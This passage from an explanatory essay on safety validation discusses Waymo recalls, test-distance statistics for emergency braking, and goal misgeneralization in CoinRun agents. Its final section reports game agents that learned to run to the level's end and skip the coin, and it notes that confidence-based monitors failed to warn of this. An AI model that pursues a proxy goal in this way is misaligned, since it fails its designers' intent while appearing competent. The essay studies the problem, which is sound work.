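The behaviour caused no collisions. Waymo also noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus, so the remaining safeguards were working.

When NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Cars running earlier releases had driven those 100 million miles, which must have included many encounters with school buses. That experience showed how the two rules behaved with inputs from the old prediction method, but it could not show how they would behave with different inputs.

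In terms of ISO's four areas, a stopped school bus had been a known scenario that was not hazardous (area 1). The new release made it an unknown hazardous scenario (area 3), although the buses and streets had not changed. Developers therefore have to assign scenarios to areas separately for each version of their software. They also have to identify triggering conditions for each version, because loading buses became a trigger only when an update changed how the software interpreted them.

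Some evidence from before an update remains valid. The new prediction method did not affect the lidar's range or how quickly the brakes responded. To find out which evidence still counts, engineers can trace where the output of the changed part goes. Here, the software uses the predictions to judge whether the car is in the way, and that judgement can lead the car to move off. Everything along this path needs new evidence. However, nearly every decision a car makes depends on predictions of what other road users will do, so a change to the prediction method affects nearly all of the car's decisions.

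Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new software on recordings of old trips. This works poorly when the car behaves differently than it did in the recording, because other drivers would then have reacted differently too. The method suits a loading school bus unusually well because the bus stands still and the test has a clear result, since the new software either keeps the car stopped or moves it. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests it ran before the August release, so it is unclear whether such a replay would have revealed the problem or whether Waymo tried one and saw nothing.

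Field monitoring was the safeguard that worked. It detected the September 22 case, for which no citation was issued, and then the rising rate. But at the mileage rate NHTSA gave, the cars would have driven about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between that case and the last installation of the fix. The fix was also an update, and it came with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. So evidence about the corrected software began to accumulate only in November, however many miles are needed to put a limit on a rare hazard.

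### What remained after the fix

The filing also suggests that the conflict between the two rules was not the only cause. Waymo's engineers had been investigating "increased rates" of illegal passing, which implies that the cars had occasionally passed school buses illegally before, for other reasons. Fixing the rule conflict would not address those other causes.

An incident on January 12, 2026 had a different cause, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, and three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise cars from a distance: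 "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. There was no crash.

The rule about school buses worked at first, and the car stayed stopped while others went by. Waymo had added remote assistants as a safeguard for when the software is uncertain, but here the assistant's answer turned a correct action into a wrong one. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. Unlike the distracted operator in Tempe, a remote assistant can cause harm by making a mistake even while paying attention, so a hazard analysis has to treat the assistant's answer as an input that may be wrong.

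Applying the guide words to "answer the car's question" would identify a missing answer, a late answer and a wrong answer. If the assistant wrongly says "yes" when the bus's signals are off, the car waits a little longer than necessary, but a wrong "no" when they are on sends the car past children. A design could let the car act on a single "yes" but require a second person to confirm every "no". That would slow down some trips, but probably not many, since the software asks only when it is unsure about a bus.

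In a letter of November 20, 2025, reported by The Washington Times, the Austin school district had already warned that the problem was continuing. The district listed 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, including one in which a car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software. Waymo installed the update in stages until November 17, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it yet. That cannot explain the January incident, which happened after the rollout had ended.

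On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency also wants to establish what caused those later incidents.

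Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the updated software also had more school weeks in which to produce them. Most of the fleet used the faulty release for about nine weeks, while the following year had perhaps 35 weeks of school. If the updated cars passed buses at only a third of the earlier weekly rate, they would still have produced as many incidents over 35 weeks as the faulty release would have in about 12, which is more than it produced in its nine. The majority is therefore compatible with a large improvement or with none. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents, which would help to decide between these, as confidential.

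Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations for passing them since March, as St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. After 12 citations in seven weeks, this is evidence of progress, but it is weakened because schools were closed for part of the time since March and a citation requires someone to record the incident. Austin is well placed to record incidents because its school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. In cities without such cameras, cars could pass buses and leave no record outside Waymo's own data.

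Waymo also points to its overall safety record, putting its rate of serious crashes at 95% below that of human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That figure can be right while the school bus problem persists, because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash, and most miles involve no school bus. An average over all driving therefore gives little information about this uncommon situation, which puts children at risk. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

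Comparing the cars with human drivers also sets a low standard at school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its November update made the cars better than people at this. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. The cars may well have met an acceptance criterion of doing better than the average driver, but they had not met one of obeying the law at every stopped bus.

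### Restricting where the cars may drive

Developers can also leave the insufficiency in place and keep the car away from the conditions that trigger it, which in ISO's terms is narrowing the operational design domain. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, that Waymo stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo relied on a software change instead. A car could easily have followed the district's restriction because it was defined by places and hours, but school buses also stop along their routes, far from any school. A restriction based on bus routes and timetables would have covered more stops but ruled out more Waymo trips.

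Waymo did choose a restriction for flooded roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and the car slowed down but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The water had been detected, so the insufficiency was in the response. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so this may have been another conflict between two reasonable rules, but the filing does not give a reason.

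On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. The recall covered 3,791 systems. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

This boundary is approximate. Neither the forecast nor the map shows where the water is, so Waymo has to exclude many dry roads to avoid a few flooded ones. The boundary can also miss a flooded road, for example when a water main bursts on a sunny day. The restriction is still useful because it does not depend on the function that failed. Waymo's staff and software can apply it before a car gets near the water.

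Freeway construction zones were harder to handle. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so a list of closures could in principle keep cars out. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, from June 16, installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25. The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 systems.

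Similar incidents recurred between October 1 and November 6, when cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the filing for recall 26E086, reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

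California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide the following week, and on November 19 it filed the recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

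The restrictions differ mainly in what tells a car, or the people who run the fleet, where the boundary is:

| What the cars must avoid | How they can know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster roads where flooding is likely | Weather information and maps | In force since April 20, 2026 as an interim remedy |
| Planned freeway closures | Notices of closures, and signs at the ramps | Six cars drove past the signs in April |
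| Freeway lanes closed by cones | The car has to recognise the cones and what they mean | Seven entries on May 18, and 11 from October 1 to November 9 |
| All freeways | Maps | In force in the whole country since November 2026 |

A car that does not recognise closed lanes cannot follow a rule to stay out of them. Nor can it rely on a map, because road crews can close a lane in minutes, before any map shows it. Waymo therefore had to widen the restriction to whole freeways, which the cars do recognise reliably. This rules out every freeway trip, including the large majority on which no lane is closed.

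The other recall of November 19 also concerned a temporary boundary. A police officer directing traffic had signalled to a Waymo car, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already completed an update to address it on November 6. An officer's signal overrides the traffic lights and applies for as long as the officer intends, even while the car can't see the officer. A car that treats the signal as over when it loses sight of the officer makes a mistake much like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had detected a second earlier.

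A restriction also has to hold for cars that are already on the road when conditions change. Heavy rain can begin during a trip and put a car outside its operational design domain. The car then needs a safe way to leave, but pulling over on a fast road that may flood is not obviously safer than driving on. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that police may also divert traffic onto a highway that the car is not allowed to use. The car then cannot both obey the officer and stay within its limits, so the developers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

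## Automatic emergency braking: how much testing bounds the unknown

Waymo could keep its cars away from flood-prone roads and closed freeways because it knew about those hazards. Engineers cannot do this for unknown unsafe scenarios. They can only limit the combined risk of those scenarios statistically, and the driving distance this requires depends mainly on how rare the hazardous behaviour must be.

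ISO's example is automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent. The European Union has required it in new cars since July 2024. The system can brake hard for an obstacle that is not there, perhaps because a steel plate in the road reflects radar much as a stopped car would. The driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

### From collision statistics to an accepted rate

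In ISO's example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as requiring a positive risk balance, because a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

Engineers set the acceptance criterion, A, by dividing the distance that all vehicles in a country drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. For example, if cars drive 500 billion km and have 50,000 such collisions, there is one collision per 10 million km, so A is one false braking per 10 million km. When the statistics are uncertain, engineers use the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. They can also add a safety factor.

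This benchmark is too strict in treating every false braking as a collision, and too lenient in assuming that the system could prevent every rear-end collision. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites insurance research in which emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 50%. With that figure, balancing false brakings against the collisions actually prevented would halve the accepted false-braking rate.

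Even a strict limit on the rate of false braking allows many events in a large fleet. If a million cars each drive 10,000 km a year, one false braking per 10 million km amounts to 1,000 a year.

### From the accepted rate to a test distance

Suppose a car brakes falsely at an average rate of R per kilometre, and every kilometre carries the same small chance regardless of what happened before. The chance of driving D kilometres with no false braking is then (1 − R)ᴰ, which for small R is almost exactly e^(−RD). This is the simplest case of the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing k events when the expected number is λ:

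P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Here λ is R times D. Let α be the highest chance engineers will tolerate of passing a car whose rate is above A. A car exactly at the limit passes a test with no event allowed with probability e^(−AD), and a worse car passes less often. Engineers therefore need e^(−AD) to be no larger than α, which gives

D = −ln(α) / A

For α = 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3, so if A is one per 10 million km, the required test distance is about 30 million km. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h for eight hours a day would take about two years to drive that far.

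Engineers can allow one false braking if they decide to do so before the test. The condition becomes e^(−AD)(1 + AD) = α, and the distance rises to about 47 million km. The extra driving makes it less likely that a good car fails through bad luck:

| False brakings allowed | Distance (million km) | Chance of passing at half the accepted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the accepted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
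| 0 | 30 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 78 | 46% | 99% |

A car that is twice as good as it needs to be will therefore probably fail any of these tests.

The distance also depends on α, for which ISO sets no required value. At the 67% confidence (1 − α) used in ISO's example, the distance here would be about 11 million km, and at 99% it would be 46 million km. Betschinske and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2.

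A confidence of 95% means that a car with a rate at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a car that passed is safe with 95% probability. To calculate the probability that a particular car is safe, engineers also need a prior, a statement of how likely each rate was before the test. ISO's formula comes from Littlewood and Wright's *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. With that prior, both readings of 95% give the same distance. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to low rates and would cut the distance from 30 million km to about 19 million without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend keeping the equal weights until there is an accepted way to build earlier knowledge into the prior.

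Littlewood and Wright studied what should happen after a failed test. Their work grew out of discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where it seemed natural to repair the fault and repeat the same test. But a car exactly at the limit, retested without any real improvement, has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 attempts. Littlewood and Wright therefore include the earlier distance and failure in the count. A car that brakes falsely after 10 million km needs another 37 million km, not 30 million, while one that does so after 25 million km needs another 22 million km.

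They consider even this too lenient for safety-critical systems and prefer to estimate how likely the system is to work without failure for a given time. Under their equal weights, a car that has just driven 30 million km without a false braking has only a 50% chance of driving another 30 million km without one. Neither method allows for a repair that makes the system worse.

### Counting harm instead of braking

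Most false brakings hurt nobody, so engineers can set a limit on harm and calculate how much false braking it allows. ISO's formula is

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

where R is now the accepted rate of false braking. P(E) is the chance that someone is exposed to danger when the car brakes, P(C) the chance that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S) the chance that the result is severe enough to count. For illustration, suppose another car is close behind in one false braking out of five, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases, and half of those collisions are severe enough. Then 1 in 100 false brakings causes the harm. The accepted rate of false braking rises a hundredfold, to one per 100,000 km, and the test distance falls to about 300,000 km.

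This saving depends entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100. If the true figure is 1 in 20, a car that barely meets the new limit causes harm once every 2 million km, five times the accepted rate. The 300,000 km test would not reveal the error, because it counts false brakings, not the harm they cause.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise several objections to this calculation in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. One is that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, so the severity estimate must account for how the car braked and who was nearby. Another is that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm. If false braking, late braking and swerving each receive the full allowance, the total harm could reach three times the accepted rate.

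Their third objection is that ISO takes the probabilities from field data and treats them as the same for every system, although a system can affect them. For example, an automated car that prefers motorways will follow more lorries, so it is more likely to meet ice falling from a lorry's roof. The choice of route matters less for emergency braking, because a human driver makes it. But a car that brakes gently at first gives the driver behind more time to react, so data from an older model with different brakes may give the wrong P(C).

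Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk over every combination of trigger (T), hazardous behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E) that could lead to the harm (H):

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

This addresses the objections, but engineers then have to justify every probability for the system under test. The limit also holds only if all harm comes from combinations that analysts have identified, so it does not cover the unknown scenarios that are the reason engineers drive the long test.

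### Splitting the rate by trigger

Engineers can also split the rate of the hazardous behaviour itself:

rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the trigger × chance of the behaviour given the trigger

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which ISO later adopted in an annex. In the paper's example, a car has to stop for stationary objects on a straight road. The trigger is an object in the road, and the hazardous behaviour is failing to detect it in time. If there is less than one object per 100 km and the car misses fewer than one in 1,000, it hits less than one object per 100,000 km. Either estimate could be wrong, and their error probabilities add up, so two estimates with 95% confidence each give a result with at least 90% confidence.

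Showing directly, with 90% confidence, that a car has no more than one collision per million km takes 2.3 million km of driving without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead split this limit into limits of one object per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 objects. If the true rates are half these limits, about 26,500 km of counting objects and 15,900 samples of the car's perception give at least an 80% chance of confirming each limit. The length of a test is inversely proportional to how often the counted event occurs, so measuring two one-in-a-thousand events is much quicker than measuring a single one-in-a-million event. Engineers can count objects with any car and produce the perception samples in a laboratory. After changing the perception software, they need to repeat only the perception measurement.

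The rate of false braking is harder to split into how often a situation occurs and how often the car errs in it. Engineers could measure how often cars cross steel plates and how often they brake for them, then do the same for every other known trigger, but the total would leave out unknown triggers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that for systems whose inner workings are opaque, rare combinations of conditions may leave "brute force testing" as the only option. Their own example avoids this problem because a car can miss an object only when one is present, so multiplying how often objects appear by the share the car misses counts every miss, whatever its cause.

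Betschinske and colleagues also split false braking in a way that covers every case, since it always starts with a false prediction of a collision. Most such predictions disappear before the car brakes. Suppose the accepted rate is one false braking per 100,000 km, and one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. The car can then make up to one false prediction per 100 km and still meet the accepted rate. Engineers can check this within a few hundred kilometres of driving.

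But they also have to establish the one-in-1,000 figure, which takes about 3,000 false predictions that don't trigger braking. At one false prediction per 100 km, collecting them takes 300,000 km of driving, the same distance as the original test. The split therefore saves driving only if the predictions come from another source, such as recordings from an earlier model replayed through the new software. Engineers then have to show that the new car would make the same kinds of false prediction on the road, and there is no established method for this.

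### What the formula assumes

The distance formula is valid only under several assumptions, each of which can fail in ordinary use:

| Assumption | How it could fail for false braking |
|---|---|
| The rate is constant | Low winter sun makes false braking more common for months |
| Events are independent | A steel plate on the way to work triggers the same car every morning |
| Test routes are representative | Test cars drive mostly on motorways and customers mostly in towns |
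| The software stays the same | An update changes how the car predicts other road users, as happened at Waymo |
| The system does not shape its own exposure | After a few false alarms, drivers leave more distance or switch the system off |
| Engineers recognise every false braking | A reviewer thinks the car braked for a cyclist when it braked for nothing |

Littlewood and Wright consider it most important that the system and its surroundings have a short memory, so that one failure does not make another more or less likely soon afterwards. Test cars that repeat the same route violate this condition, because the hundredth lap adds little information about places off that route.

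The choice of roads can greatly affect what testing reveals. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a deliberately simple emergency braking program on drone recordings of traffic in Germany. It never braked in almost 36,000 km of motorway driving, but it braked at least 169 times in 602 km at intersections. These counts include justified braking, and a production system would brake far less often. Even so, testing only on motorways would reveal almost nothing about how this program behaves in towns.

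Betschinske and Peters also studied how people decide whether a braking was false. Researchers use different criteria for a justified braking: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was dangerous, or a collision would have happened without it. Three people with a background in automotive engineering rated 204 of the program's brakings on a five-point scale, and all three gave the same overall rating for 73% of them. Some disagreements were only about degree, and the raters saw a plain overhead view without camera images. But in a test that allows no false brakings, one disputed case can decide whether the car passes.

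Wang and colleagues report a much larger test at the car maker Li Auto, whose emergency braking model learned from fleet data. For the first 10 million km, the model only recorded when it would have braked. Experts reviewed every case and found more than 100 correct decisions for each false one. Li Auto then let the model apply the brakes, and hundreds of thousands of cars drove over a billion km in six months. The average distance between accidents was 35% longer than with the company's older, rule-based system.

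This is good evidence that the new system is better than the old one, but it does not give a rate of false braking. If the model had correctly decided to brake 1,000 times in the first 10 million km, a ratio of 100 to 1 would allow up to ten false decisions, or one per million km. Even with no false decisions, that distance could only show a rate below about one per 3.3 million km, at 95% confidence. The billion kilometres could support a much lower limit, but for that phase Li Auto reported accidents, identified from impact sensors and customer reports. False braking without a collision would not appear in those figures.

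### Ways to shorten the test

Testing for long enough is practical for some driver assistance systems because the driver can correct most mistakes, so a higher failure rate is acceptable. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that may fail once in 1,000 hours. By the formula above, engineers could show this with 3,000 hours of driving without a failure. At Level 3 the driver is no longer watching, so the acceptable rate is far lower. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building such a system first and then trying to prove its safety by driving alone, which would take a large fleet many years. A draft ISO document suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske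 and colleagues point out that the usual calculation would give a distance nobody could drive.

In their review, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental rated ten ways to reduce the test driving, though they call the ratings subjective. They found that none of the ten was "free from missing links or other substantial shortcomings", and that nothing could fully replace tests on real roads. The ten include the splits by harm and by trigger, accepting lower confidence, and Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior. Another is redundancy, which Werling and colleagues illustrate with three sensors that stop the car if at least two detect a pedestrian.

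In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 encounters, so the calculation cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. But if fog blinds two sensors at once in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the system fails about ten times as often as calculated, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such fog.

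The remaining five approaches have different weaknesses:

| Approach | How it could save driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | Engineers evaluate the data continuously and can continue after an event | It rarely shortens a test in which no event occurs |
| Difficult routes | Cars drive where false braking is more likely, and engineers correct for this afterwards | Nobody has demonstrated the correction in road tests |
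| Extreme value analysis | Engineers estimate the rate of false braking from how often the car almost brakes falsely | The result depends on how they measure "almost" |
| Replaying old recordings | New software runs on data from earlier drives | New sensors would have recorded different data |
| Scenario-based testing | Simulations or test tracks produce rare situations on demand | There is no agreed way to convert scenarios into kilometres |

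Betschinske and colleagues consider extreme value analysis and the split by trigger especially worth pursuing because both also give engineers information about what happens before a false braking.

### What a clean test bounds

If all the assumptions hold, driving 30 million km without a false braking supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the car brakes falsely less than once per 10 million km on average. The claim covers unknown triggers as well as known ones, because every false braking counts, whatever its cause. It does not cover failures to brake for real obstacles.

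The result also does not limit the number of unknown triggers. One trigger that a car meets once every 10 million km gives the same total rate of false braking as a thousand triggers that it meets once every 10 billion km each, provided that every encounter causes false braking. A trigger that a car meets once every 100 million km has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test.

The limit is also much weaker for any particular condition. If 0.1% of the test distance is on roads with steel plates, the cars drive only 30,000 km on them. For these roads, the clean test shows only that false braking occurs less than once per 10,000 km. A driver who crosses steel plates every day could therefore face a far higher risk than average, even though the car has passed. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of language models, with queries in place of kilometres.

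## The CoinRun game agent: goal misgeneralization and its triggering conditions

Waymo's engineers could trace the school bus failure to two rules that people had written. A program trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, so it has no written rules to trace a failure to. Its engineers choose the reward and the training situations, then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

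CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters, saws and pits to reach a coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent was a neural network that received the screen image and chose the moves. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and received a reward only for reaching the coin. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right end.

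In the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped the gaps, but it mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right, regardless of what was on the screen. The agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it. An evaluator who saw only the agent's success rate, without the program's for comparison, could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for coins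 but was not very good at finding them.

### A few moved coins in training

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They counted failures in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of levels with a moved coin rose. Most of the improvement came with the first 2%, when this kind of failure was down to roughly a third. Agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because fetching a coin from an odd place is harder than running to the right.

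Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone, so a program can show it without containing a goal that someone could find by inspecting it. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it always had a partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and lost points.

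### The driving analysis for a game agent

The steps that engineers use for a car can be filled in for CoinRun without much strain:

| Step | CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Component fault | None |
| Specification | A reward for reaching the coin, which is what the designers wanted |
| Functional insufficiency | Training never separated "reach the coin" from "reach the end of the level" |
| Triggering condition | A level in which the coin is somewhere other than the end |
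| Hazardous behaviour | The agent skilfully runs past the coin |
| Contributing factor | The coin does not happen to lie in the agent's path |
| Measure | Move the coin in some training levels, or use the agent only where the coin is at the end |

Unlike low sun or heavy rain, this trigger does not make the task harder. A coin halfway along the level is often easier to reach than one at the end. Engineers who look for triggers by asking what would make the task harder, a reasonable method for cameras and brakes, would probably never try moving the coin.

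Long testing would not have revealed the problem either, if the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. A car that drives 30 million km will occasionally meet a steel plate, but the original CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the end of the level. Even a billion levels without a failure would therefore place no limit on how often the agent fails when someone moves the coin.

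### Is it a performance insufficiency?

The CoinRun agent fails to meet a correct specification even though no component is faulty, so at first it seems to have a performance insufficiency, a technical limit like a camera's range. It matters to engineers that a system near such a limit may give some warning, such as low confidence in what it has detected, and that a second system can often compensate for the first.

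In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a drop in a CoinRun agent's confidence could warn of this failure. They let the agent hand over to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. They tried five measures of confidence, all based on how strongly the agent favoured one move over the others, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. The agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and asked most often at the end wall, after it had passed the coin.

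A threshold set to flag the agent's least confident 20% of moments in training also flagged very nearly 20% of moments in the test, so moving the coin had hardly changed the agent's overall confidence. Asking for help improved the results, but asking at random moments improved them more than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask. A detector trained to flag unusual screens did only about as well as asking at random.

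This distinction from cars is weaker than it appears, since lidar software can also be confidently wrong, as Patel and Jung's thresholds showed. The timing seems different, because the agent's confidence fell when the expected reward failed to arrive, which is too late to be useful.

A second copy of the agent does not help much either. Armstrong's and Trinh's teams each trained their own agents on the standard levels and got the same failure, so two such agents checking each other would agree. Two identical cameras would also both fail in low sun, which is why engineers add a radar, which fails in different conditions. The equivalent here is an agent of a different design. But that agent would still have been trained on levels where both goals earned the same reward, so nothing in its training would favour the coin.

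The goal an agent learns can nevertheless depend on chance. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and evaluated them over 10 million episodes (single plays of the game). They traced the preference to the colour channel an agent had learned to use to detect its target, and found that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Training again with only the random seed changed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, could change the preference.

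Copies of an agent may disagree when two goals are about equally easy to learn, and engineers can treat the disagreement as a warning. But running to the right is probably so much simpler than finding a coin that nearly all copies of the CoinRun agent will learn to do that.

The best evidence for calling this a performance insufficiency is that the agent may not detect the coin at all. Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs, directly on levels with moved coins, to decide when to request help for the agent. The helper that received the screen image triggered requests in 11.4% of moments when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal state triggered requests in 6.1% of moments with a coin and 13.4% without one. It had learned to request help near ledges, apparently because the internal state contained no information about coins.

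Unlike a camera that needs a better sensor to make out a pedestrian, an agent that doesn't register the coin needs different training levels. The same kind of network finds the coin after training on levels where the coin's position matters. A larger or more skilful network trained on the original levels would have been no more likely to learn to prefer the coin.

The mapping therefore holds for the trigger and the hazardous behaviour but is poor for the insufficiency. If ISO's two kinds are the only choices, this is an insufficiency of specification, because a requirement on the training levels was missing. As with the dog and the gate, though, nobody would have known beforehand to write that requirement. Analysts would do better to record "training did not separate these two goals" as a separate kind of insufficiency, so that they know what to look for.

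### Separating what always went together

The search starts with a list of everything that accompanied the reward throughout training. For CoinRun the list would include the coin, the end wall, the right-hand edge of the level and movement to the right. The analyst then takes two features at a time, builds a situation that contains one without the other, and watches which of them the agent follows. The experiments by Koch and colleagues can all be read as steps in such a search:

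| What went together in training | Situation that separates them | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The coin and the end of the level | The coin is at a random place | Ran on to the end |
| Cheese and the top right corner of a maze | The cheese is at a random place | Went to the corner |
| The target's colour and its shape | A yellow star and a red gem | Went to the star |
| Collecting keys and opening more chests | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

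In the last case, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

The number of pairs among n features is n(n − 1)/2. Ten features give 45 pairs, which a small team could work through in a few days, but 1,000 features give 499,500. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in no more than 1% of cases takes about 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for each of the 499,500 pairs would take about 150 million runs, which may be possible in a fast simulator but not on a road.

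Analysts who know the intended goal can reduce this work by starting with the 999 pairs that include it. They can also vary many features at once. If they can switch all 1,000 on and off independently, and do so at random in each new situation, any given pair will have one feature present without the other in about half of the situations. After 24 situations, the chance that some pair has never been separated in this way is below 3%. Random coin placement probably worked so well because it separated the coin from the wall, the edge and the length of the run all at once. But when a system fails such a test, the analyst still has to find out which feature caused the failure, and many real features, such as rain and wet roads, cannot vary independently.

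Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a complete pairwise search on a small scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some in two stages with a different target in each. Then they offered every agent each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times, for about three million runs in total.

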